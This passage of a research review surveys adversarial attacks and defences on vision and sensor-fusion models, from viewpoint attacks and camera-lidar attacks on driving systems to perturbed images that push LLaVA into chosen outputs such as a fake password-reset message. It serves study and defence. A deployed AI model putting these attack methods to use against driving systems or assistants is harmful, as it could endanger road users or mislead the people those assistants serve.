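When Wang and colleagues attacked more views of the MSRC images, every method became less accurate, though RDML remained the most accurate. Each test on that dataset used only 42 images. In most of the datasets, the "views" are different numerical descriptions of one picture, such as its texture and edges. Altering the picture changes all of them, so an attack on a single view is a less realistic threat than it would be with separate cameras.

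### Viewpoints that cause errors without any perturbation

A network can also fail because it sees an unaltered object from an unusual angle. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, treat the choice of viewpoint as the attack. Six numbers describe the viewpoint, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. They render the images with a neural radiance field, a model that learns an object's appearance from photographs and can show it from any viewpoint.

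Bad viewpoints tend to form several separate regions, and these regions are similar for objects of the same class. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for a probability distribution with several peaks instead of a single worst angle. Their training method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves

min over W of Σ max over p_i of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), y_i)] + λ · H(p_i) }.

Here W stands for the classifier's weights, p_i is the distribution of viewpoints for object i, v is a viewpoint drawn from p_i, and R(v) is the rendered image. The entropy term H favors a broad distribution, so the search doesn't settle on one angle. Finding the distribution for one object takes about three minutes, compared with eight hours for an earlier method. To save more time, VIAT updates only some of the objects in each round and sometimes reuses the distribution of another object in the same class.

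Ruan and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes and set aside a tenth of them for validation. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these classes and on images rendered from the worst viewpoints their search found.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, worst viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, worst viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
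| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With random viewpoints added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Training on random viewpoints improved robustness somewhat, but searching for viewpoints that caused errors and training on those improved it much more. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, whereas adversarial training against pixel perturbations usually lowers it considerably.

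VIAT's improvement carries over to other datasets, but it is much smaller on most of them. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0% on an earlier set of adversarial viewpoints and from 57.4% to 65.9% on one multi-view dataset. On five others, including ObjectNet, which contains photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, it rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Small gains are expected because the worst viewpoints are rare in these datasets, but they also mean that VIAT has solved only part of the problem.

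The paper's largest benchmark, ImageNet-V+, has about 100,000 images from adversarial viewpoints. Of 40 models without VIAT, the best reached 29.4% accuracy. A VIAT-trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, reached 79.3%, but the benchmark uses the same 1,000 objects, most of which were used in VIAT training. Networks trained to withstand pixel perturbations did badly on the benchmark, so robustness to one kind of change doesn't imply robustness to the other. The accuracy of models that combine images and text was also 19 to 63 points lower than on ImageNet.

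Ruan and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to viewpoints by adding noise to the six camera parameters instead of the pixels. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150. If the other parameters stay fixed, a radius of 0.1 allows a rotation of up to 18° about one axis but only 3° about another. These certificates apply to images rendered by the radiance field, not to photographs of the object.

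All these classifiers took one image at a time. A system with several cameras around an object would usually have at least one ordinary view, which should help. It would still need a way to tell that the confident answer from a bad angle is wrong.

### How one altered input can overrule two clean ones

Unlike viewpoints, each kind of sensor data usually has its own network. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022, first released in 2021) expected two clean inputs to help protect a fusion model when an attacker alters the third, and tested this in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*.

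Combining several inputs helped very little. By the calculation for averaged scores, an attacker who controls one of three inputs has to lower that input's score by 3m, compared with m to fool its network alone. This is little protection if the network is very easy to fool. On CIFAR-10, for example, the standard ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm about eight times as large as He and colleagues needed against an undefended network. Merging features instead of averaging scores is not inherently safer. A fusion model trained on clean data learns how to use each feature but not how to handle a modality that contradicts the others, and nothing limits how large a false feature can become.

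The experiments covered three tasks:

- naming the action in a kitchen video from its frames, its motion and its sound;
- finding cars and other road users in KITTI, a driving dataset, from a camera image, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras;
- judging whether a film review is positive or negative from the speaker's video, voice and words.

The attacks used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/256 for video and motion and 16/256 for the driving data. For text, the attacker could replace one word in each sentence. The table compares ordinary fusion, which joins the features of all three inputs, with the defence that Yang and colleagues propose. The last column gives a baseline for both, the results of a model that never receives the attacked input. The figures for cars are average precision, a standard score for object detectors.

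| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out defence | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Video frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Actions | Motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Actions | Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | Camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars | Lidar depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Reviews | Voice | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
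| Reviews | Video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Reviews | Words | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Without an attack, ordinary fusion scored 30.2% on actions, 93.5% on cars and 79.8% on reviews. The car results are the most striking because any two of the inputs are enough to score above 90%, yet ordinary fusion did not use this information under attack. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks was no better, scoring 3% to 13% on cars.

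The attacker doesn't need to know the other inputs. Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a classifier that used only one modality, then applied them to the fusion model's input. The fusion model's accuracy on actions still fell below 0.5%. However, the classifier used the same feature extractors as the fusion model, so the attacker still knew part of the fusion model.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

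The defence adds a small network that compares the features of the k modalities and estimates k + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being the altered one and one for none of them being altered. The model also has k + 1 ways of merging the features. One uses all the modalities, and each of the others leaves one out. If z stands for the features, e_i(z) for the merged result without modality i, and o_i(z) for the probability that modality i is the altered one, the final features are

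Σ o_i(z) · e_i(z),

where the last term of the sum uses every modality. If the network is 90% sure that someone has altered the camera image, the version without the camera gets 90% of the weight.

During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each modality in turn, computing the attacks against the whole defended model. They trained the odd-one-out network to identify the altered modality and the fusion layers to predict correctly. They left the feature extractors unchanged, so on KITTI this training updated only about 3% of the model's weights. The clean score for cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, while accuracy on the other two tasks rose slightly.

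The network identified the altered modality most reliably where the inputs overlapped most. Under attack, it was right 94% to 98% of the time on KITTI, but only 73% to 89% of the time on kitchen videos, where sound and motion often carry different information. It also wrongly flagged a third of the clean videos. A rival method that learned a weight for each modality and also trained on attacks scored 42% to 57% on cars, so most of the additional gain there probably comes from identifying the altered input.

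The evidence is weaker for film reviews. With a random odd-one-out network instead of the trained one, the model scored 74.5% against attacks on the voice input, slightly more than the full defence. Ordinary adversarial training of the fusion layers may therefore explain the whole improvement on that input. The attacks took the defence into account, but they used only ten steps of PGD, and a longer attack could lower all of these figures.

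### When training on one channel weakens another

Training on attacks against only one sensor can make a model less robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, studied detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and a lidar scan. Their attacks changed the image's pixel values and moved the scan's points. They compared early fusion with a design they call late fusion, which extracts features from each sensor separately and then joins them.

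Before any adversarial training, both fusion models withstood attacks on one sensor better than a detector that used only that sensor. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, but the size of the attacks may explain the difference. This study trained against image perturbations of only 2 brightness levels, compared with 16 for the attacks on KITTI, and all the detectors did very badly under the strongest attacks on the whole image. A second sensor can increase the perturbation an attacker needs and still not help against larger perturbations.

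Early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion against attacks on the whole image, but not against the other attacks. This contradicts the common expectation that processing the sensors separately limits the damage from an attack.

Adversarial training on the camera alone made the early-fusion model less robust to most camera attacks. It also reduced the model's score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training on attacks against one sensor often reduced robustness to attacks on the other as well. This is likely because the model learns to rely less on the attacked sensor and more on the one that was always clean in training, which makes attacks on that sensor more damaging.

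Limiting the training attacks to the areas around cars worked better and had smaller side effects. With attacks on the whole image, the detector became too cautious and drew poor boxes even on clean images. Training on joint attacks on both sensors avoided many of these problems, but Wang and colleagues found that it improved robustness only slightly. They tested on 202 images and used a quick form of adversarial training with one-step attacks, so a more thorough method might do better. Yang and colleagues' training may have avoided the imbalance because it attacked every modality in turn and left the feature extractors unchanged.

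### Giving fragile modalities more attention

Attacking all modalities equally in training may also be a mistake if some are much easier to exploit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, measure this with a linear approximation. Let x_m be the features of modality m and g_m the loss gradient for those features. If the attacker may change each modality by a share w_m of a total strength λ, relative to the size of its features, the loss rises by about

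λ · Σ w_m · ‖g_m‖ · ‖x_m‖.

The vulnerability of modality m is ‖g_m‖ · ‖x_m‖. Suppose three modalities have vulnerabilities of 6, 3 and 1. Splitting the attack equally raises the loss by 3.3λ, while splitting it in proportion to vulnerability raises it by 4.6λ. Zhang and colleagues used this principle to build a stronger attack.

Their defence, VARMAT, adds a penalty on the gradients, β · Σ ‖g_m‖, to adversarial training. The most fragile modalities contribute most to the penalty, so training reduces their gradients most. The penalty leaves out the size of the features because a network could otherwise lower it by shrinking them. In their tests, this shortcut appeared to work very well against attacks on the features, with 72.8% to 75.8% robust accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 3% and 30% against attacks on the raw inputs. VARMAT kept between 10% and 54% against the same raw-input attacks.

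The paper reports robustness improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain among several combinations of training method and attack:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy without VARMAT | With VARMAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | 55.8% | 68.5% | 12.7 points |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 35.8% | 58.0% | 22.2 points |
| AVMNIST (written and spoken digits) | 1.6% | 12.7% | 11.2 points |

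Other gains were much smaller, down to 0.4 points on CMU-MOSEI. The AVMNIST result is also less impressive than it looks, because 12.7% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

Apart from the check on raw inputs, all the attacks altered features that an encoder had already computed. This makes different modalities easier to compare, but a real attacker has to find an image or a sound that produces those features. The fixed total strength is also artificial, because someone who can alter both a video and its soundtrack doesn't usually have to change one less to change the other more.

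### Cameras and radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much current driving models rely on each sensor. The study ran five fusion models on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. The researchers altered the camera images in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and a distortion that imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. They altered the radar data in three ways, by giving points false distances, adding ghost points and deleting real ones.

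These perturbations, including the blur and ghost points, were fixed at a chosen strength and not optimized to harm a particular model, so the tests resemble sensor faults more than white-box attacks. Only one sensor was faulty at a time. The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with two severe radar faults for four of the models. It gives relative changes because the models' clean scores differed between the camera and radar tests.

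| Model and measure | Camera: strong vertical blur | Radar: distances wrong by 200% | Radar: 70% of points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN, detection score | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN, distance error | +333% | +17% | +2% |

Camera faults did far more damage than radar faults, and moderate ones were often nearly as bad as severe ones. Blurred images and false radar readings have no common scale of severity, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the design of the models. A camera provides dense information, while radar provides only scattered points. The detectors typically use the camera to propose objects, keep only the radar points that match a proposal, and give unreliable points less weight.

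The models' tolerance of radar faults is therefore not much of a strength. If losing 70% of the radar points makes so little difference, the radar contributes too little to compensate when the camera fails. A targeted attack on the few points that pass the filter might also do more harm than random errors.

The detection results probably understate the damage that camera perturbations can do, because the researchers altered only the front camera of the six on each nuScenes car. Under nearly every strong camera perturbation, RADIANT's score levelled off at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35, most plausibly because the models missed almost everything in front of the car but still detected objects normally elsewhere. The other cameras could not compensate because they mostly film different parts of the scene, and multiple cameras provide redundancy only where their views overlap.

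Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensors agree. If the camera puts an object at d_c metres and the radar at d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, the disagreement is roughly

|d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r).

Distances of 20 and 35 metres with uncertainties of 1 and 2 metres give a value of 5, a clear sign that something is wrong. With only two sensors, however, the check does not show which one to ignore. The paper proposes using predictions of the current scene from previous moments to decide, but does not test the idea.

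### Attacks on several inputs at once

A test that alters one input assumes that the attacker can reach only that input. This assumption may not hold when several inputs come from the same sensor. In the kitchen videos, the motion data are computed from the video frames, and on KITTI, the stereo depth map comes from camera images. An attacker who interferes with the camera may therefore alter two of the three inputs.

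The odd-one-out network cannot identify two altered inputs, since it can only report that one input is wrong or that none is. If the two altered inputs agree with each other, it might exclude the clean one. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several modalities to future work. MMCert offers a proven guarantee when an attacker alters several modalities, but only if the changes affect a small part of each.

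The consensus rule also matters more when the attacker can reach several sensors. Suppose each of three sensors has its own network with a margin of m, and the attacker has a separate budget for each sensor. The table shows how far the attacker must lower each attacked sensor's score.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Average of the scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0m | Cannot succeed |
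| Two | 1.5m | 1.0m |
| Three | 1.0m | 1.0m |

A majority vote among three sensors gives complete protection against an attack on one of them, provided the other two are right, but it is easier to fool than an average once the attacker controls two. None of these studies tested such a vote. It would also need each sensor to be accurate alone, and often they are not. In the kitchen videos, classifiers identified the right action 18.7% of the time from the frames alone, 19.0% from the motion, 12.1% from the sound and 30.2% from all three together. A vote among such weak classifiers would probably lose much of the accuracy gained by fusion.

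## Physical tests with printed objects, moving cameras and vehicle sensors

An attacker can control every pixel of a recorded image but has less control when altering a real object, because the pixels then also depend on the light and on the camera's distance and angle, all of which change as a vehicle moves. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether this movement is enough to protect a vehicle.

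### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial examples are largely not a concern for object detectors. They attacked YOLO, a network that locates and labels the objects in a scene. They cropped 100 photographs to the stop sign, perturbed each one in three ways, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The perturbations were large, up to 51/255 for the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO found a stop sign.

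| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version of the same method | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small perturbation (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none had a clear effect. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the fine patterns no longer being visible. However, YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the attacks could not have lowered the detection rate much further.

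A coarser pattern worked better from further away. It came from a fast gradient sign attack on a separate road-sign classifier, using 30 other signs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 7% and 30%. Each perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance, which need not be short.

The researchers also stuck printed signs onto a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames. Since a car's camera captures a sign in many frames, they suggested that a rolling majority vote over the frames would be enough protection. They did not test this vote. They also computed each perturbation from a single view, so their experiment did not include an attacker who expects the camera to move.

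In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a reply OpenAI published the same month, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by 0.2% let a classifier recognise the cat again. Athalye then used expectation over transformation to compute one perturbation for many randomly resized copies, and it fooled the classifier at all the chosen sizes. The technique also worked with random rotations and shifts.

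Athalye and colleagues extended this to solid objects. Besides the turtle that was classified as a rifle, they printed a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs, something else incorrect in 31 and a baseball in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In simulations of 200 combinations of object and target class, the attack produced the target class from 83.4% of viewpoints on average.

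These results undermine the proposed vote. Suppose a car takes a majority vote over five frames and the attack succeeds or fails independently in each. A perturbation that works in 10% of frames defeats the vote only 1% of the time, but one that works in 82% of frames, like the turtle's, defeats it 96% of the time. Voting over views therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed if the perturbation works from only a few positions, but more likely to succeed if it works from most of them.

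The range of views remained in dispute. In the simulations used to design the turtle and the baseball, the camera's distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, whereas a stop sign becomes six times as wide in the image as a car approaches from 30 metres to 5 metres. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and that their method offers no guarantee outside the chosen range.

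### From classifiers to object detectors

The turtle fooled a classifier, which labels an image that mostly shows one object, whereas an object detector must first find the object. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, tested YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on altered stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had built to fool classifiers. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones, probably because the classifiers had received tight, resized crops of the signs, which remove most of the effect of distance and angle. Object detectors place their boxes less exactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing.

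Two months later, three of the same researchers made a sign that did fool an object detector (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They optimised a pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. A tiny change could fool Faster R-CNN in a single image, but fooling it across many views required conspicuous changes to the whole sign. Of three printed patterns, only the most extreme worked well. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller real sign nearby.

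Combining the paper's separate counts gives a detection rate for the extreme pattern of 16% at far and medium distances, but 81% at close range. A car might therefore still detect the sign, but later than it should.

Patterns that work from many views are also harder to remove. Halving the image resolution and then restoring the original size defeated all ten attacks on single images. The same resizing did little against one of the patterns designed for many views. Faster R-CNN found the sign in 8 of 110 frames, up from 1.

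In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) covered a stop sign with an altered poster or put stickers on part of it, and filmed it from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away. They achieved higher success rates by simulating changes in the sign's size, position and perspective during the attack. The table gives the share of video frames in which the object detector missed the sign.

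| Altered sign and object detector | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster designed for YOLO v2, tested on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

A majority vote over the outdoor frames would have missed the sign with YOLO v2 but not with Faster R-CNN. Accepting a sign that either network found would therefore have helped outdoors, at least against a poster designed for YOLO v2 alone. In the laboratory, a second network would have added little. Eykholt and colleagues left tests with a moving vehicle to future work.

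### One object that evades a camera and a lidar

Stickers and posters change an object's colours but hardly affect a lidar scan. An attacker could instead aim a separate device at each sensor. In the survey *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) found that such devices usually require knowledge of the sensor hardware, and that their success depends on the vehicle's speed and distance. One method of blinding a camera with light worked only from 0.5 to 2 metres away. The attacker would also have to synchronise the two devices.

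Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, avoided this problem by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors at once. They began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface is a mesh of points. They simulated the camera image and lidar scan it would produce, ran the vehicle's networks on both, and moved the mesh points to make the networks less confident that anything was there. The altered shape S′ minimises

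E[c_camera(t(S′)) + c_lidar(t(S′)) + λ · R(S′)],

where c is each network's confidence, t is a random change of position and angle, R is a penalty for shapes that are hard to print or place on the road, and λ is a weight. No mesh point could move more than 2 cm along any axis.

The lidar software made this difficult because it groups points into the cells of a grid. A point that moves slightly often stays in the same cell, so the attack gets no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of this grouping, much as earlier researchers had done to overcome gradient masking. The full method hid a traffic cone in all 100 scenes of one test. A search without gradients, which tried twice as many shapes, succeeded in 9% of scenes, and random dents of a similar size succeeded in 8%.

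The targets were the networks in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion. These are the main results for cones and for a cube with 75 cm sides:

| Test | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into 100 recorded road scenes | Simulated effect on camera and lidar | Found in 100 | Found in 0 |
| Full-size cube on a road | Real lidar | Found in 84 of 99 frames | Found in 1 of 108 frames |
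| Miniature cone on a model road | Real camera and lidar | Found at 19 of 20 positions | Found at 2 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator | Simulated camera and lidar | 0 crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

An attack on both sensors counted as successful only if both networks missed the object. A successful attack would therefore defeat any rule for combining their detections, even one that accepts an object reported by either sensor. That rule makes objects hardest to hide, although it also makes false objects easier to add.

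In the recorded scenes, the attack also hid a bench every time and a child's toy car 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the networks. Averaging over positions helped here too, raising the success rate from about 80% to 96% with the cone placed between 5 and 35 metres away.

The evidence from real sensors is more limited. The full-size test used only a lidar because the researchers lost access to their vehicle, and all 108 frames show the same cube on the same road. The only test with both real sensors used a cone at less than a sixth of its normal size. Its 90% success rate came from 20 positions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Those positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car, where detecting the cone would often be too late because braking from 25 miles per hour takes about 7 metres. The only evidence that the object evades both sensors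 from further away comes from simulation.

In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h and stopped for the normal cone every time, but both of its networks missed the altered cone in every frame. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions, but they did not test either. Changing an object's shape may also alter the signal a radar receives.

### Attacks through the camera features

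In a middle-fusion model, corrupting the shared features through the camera may be enough to fool the whole system. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues tested a model that projects image features into three dimensions and merges them with lidar features. They simulated an object on the roof of a car and adjusted its shape and colours to make the model miss the car. A single object could hide many different cars from the model in many scenes.

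To find out which sensor was responsible, they optimised the object using gradients from only one branch of the model at a time, while still showing it to both sensors. Attacks through the lidar branch were very weak, while those through the image branch were much stronger. Adding the camera made the model easier to fool than one using lidar alone. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that one altered input can override clean ones in a fusion model.

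The object could also make the model detect nonexistent cars far from the object. This happens partly because the model projects image features into three dimensions, and an error in matching pixels to lidar points can put a false feature in a distant place. Adversarial training combined with removing noise from the features made it much harder to hide cars, but was less successful against these distant false detections.

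All of this comes from simulation, which left out reflections, shadows and transparent materials. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes an attack by Abdelfattah and colleagues, who also adjusted one object's shape and surface to deceive a camera and a lidar.

### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A vehicle could check for attacks while driving by comparing what its sensors report. Some late-fusion systems already do this when they match detections. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, describe a common rule. The system projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and accepts the match if

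(area shared by the two boxes) / (total area they cover) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the side of the other, the ratio is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. With τ at 0.5, the system treats them as one object.

This check compares directions but not distances. A false lidar object twice as far away and twice as large as the real one projects onto the same part of the image, so the boxes still match. Khan and colleagues cite "frustum attacks" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which are harder to notice because they keep the camera and lidar consistent. Also checking distance, as Zhou and colleagues proposed for cameras and radar, would require a reliable distance estimate from the camera.

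Comparing detections across sensors or frames would also have failed to expose the altered cone in the simulator, because both networks missed it in every frame. A check on the raw lidar points might work better, since the cone still reflects the laser. The rooftop object should be easier to expose. Attacks through the lidar branch were weak, so a separate lidar network would probably still detect the car that the fusion model missed.

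None of these physical tests included a check of this kind, so they provide no detection or false-alarm rates. They do show why false alarms would be a problem. The lidar network missed the normal cube in 15% of frames. If a camera had detected the cube every time, a system that raised an alarm at each disagreement would have raised a false alarm in each of those frames.

Waiting for five disagreements in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 13,000 sequences if the misses were independent. In practice they often occur together, for example when an object is at an awkward angle. At ten scans a second, waiting for five scans also takes half a second, in which a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres.

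### Few objects, old software and unknown frequency

The review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, most of which attack a single sensor. The weaknesses they identify in the field are limited real-world testing, short evaluations and a lack of defences that check whether the sensors agree. Their own demonstration, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an object that isn't there, was also a simulation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and related systems, also lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

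The physical tests show that one object can fool a network from many viewpoints, and that one shape can evade both a camera and a lidar under some conditions. They cover only a few stop signs, a turtle, a baseball, a cube and a cone, at a handful of sites. The software is also old. Cao and colleagues attacked versions of Apollo no newer than 2021, and the stop-sign experiments used object detectors from 2018 or earlier. The success rates from these tests can't be applied to the systems in today's vehicles, which may be harder or easier to fool.

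There is also little evidence about how often anyone attempts such attacks outside research. Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to study adversarial examples, said he knew of no real case in an early interview with Popular Science, *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total does not separate attacks from other causes. Ordinary errors can also look like attacks. According to Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See*, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University documented a Tesla that mistook a highway junction sign for a speed limit of 105 miles per hour.

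## Experiments on models that combine images and language

A camera and a lidar each measure the scene. Many recent models combine an image with language, and researchers call these multimodal too, but the words usually add no measurement of the scene, so an attacker who can alter the image may control all the evidence the model has about it.

### How images and text share one space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. During training, CLIP compares each image in a batch with every caption in the batch. If s_j is the cosine similarity between the image and caption j, that caption gets the probability

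exp(s_j/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ),

where the sum runs over all the captions and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities react to small differences. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each image, and of the true image for each caption. Suppose τ is 0.05 and an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with three captions. The first caption then gets a probability of 87%. If a perturbation swaps the first two similarities, this falls to 12%.

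CLIP can sort images into classes without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "Picture of a parrot", and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Later models added more modalities to the shared embedding space. ImageBind links them through images, while LanguageBind links video, sound and thermal images to text.

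Language models can also take the output of an image encoder as input. In LLaVA, an open model, a small projection network converts the encoder's features into vectors like those the language model receives for words. The language model processes these vectors along with a question and generates an answer one word fragment at a time. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through all three networks and use them to change the pixels so that the correct answer becomes less likely.

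### Language as evidence and language as a question

A second modality gives independent evidence if it would still carry information about the scene after an attack on the first. The soundtrack of a kitchen video meets this condition, as does a caption by someone who saw the original scene. CLIP's class phrases do not, because they are the same for every image. A question to LLaVA also fails, because it specifies what to look for but not what is there.

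A warning in the prompt also gives the model no new evidence about what the image shows. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, told LLaVA that the image might be, or definitely was, adversarially perturbed, and also tried putting random characters or an unrelated sentence before the request. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, these prompts barely helped against a strong attack.

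### The image encoder as the weak point

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, with several image encoders. They tested each version on 500 images per dataset. The table gives results for captions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and for questions about images from VQAv2. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The attacks were white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

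| Image encoder | Adversarial training of the encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 121.3 | 1.6 | 75.5% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classes only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 57.9% | 13.2% |
| FARE | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 108.7 | 17.9 | 67.1% | 19.1% |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with text, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 45.3 | 67.5% | 32.4% |
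| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with text | 120.3 | 53.1 | 72.4% | 37.6% |

With ordinary CLIP, performance under attack fell to almost nothing. FARE's training keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's so it can replace CLIP in an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits its robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained from the start on adversarial images and their captions. It is the same size as CLIP and almost as accurate on clean images, but it still lost about half its score under attack.

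They conclude that adversarial pretraining on images with text matters more than scale alone. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the ViT-B/16 encoder was smaller and had seen far fewer images. The AdvXL-G result gives some support to the conclusion, since AdvXL-G is larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but did worse after its extra training on ImageNet classes.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the attack. A single run of 100 steps, using one correct answer per question, left LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2. The attack in the table reduced accuracy to zero by using several correct answers, then repeating the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had not yet succeeded.

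In a separate test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as "Please Reset Your Password". With 10,000 steps per attack on 25 images, the attack worked almost every time against ordinary CLIP, usually against FARE at 8/255, and rarely against AdvXLCLIP-L.

Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the strongest attack at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised average question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. Updating the encoder during this training made captions less robust, so the best version left it unchanged.

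LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is much smaller than today's leading commercial models, so the scores can't be applied to them. The attack would still work the same way on any model if the attacker has its weights and image encoder.

### Several encoders in one model

Malik and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between several of the image encoders they tested, even though every version used the same language model. A perturbation made for the CLIP version reduced its caption score to 2.0, but the version with FARE, a robust encoder, still scored 114.1 on the same images, compared with 117.9 on clean ones. Attacks on the FARE version transferred better, reducing the CLIP version's score from 126.5 to 44.9, probably because FARE started as a copy of CLIP.

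They then gave LLaVA two encoders at once and attacked the whole model. These are the COCO caption scores at 8/255. AdvXL-H is closely related to AdvXL-G. The clean scores come from the single-attack test.

| Encoders | Clean | Single attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
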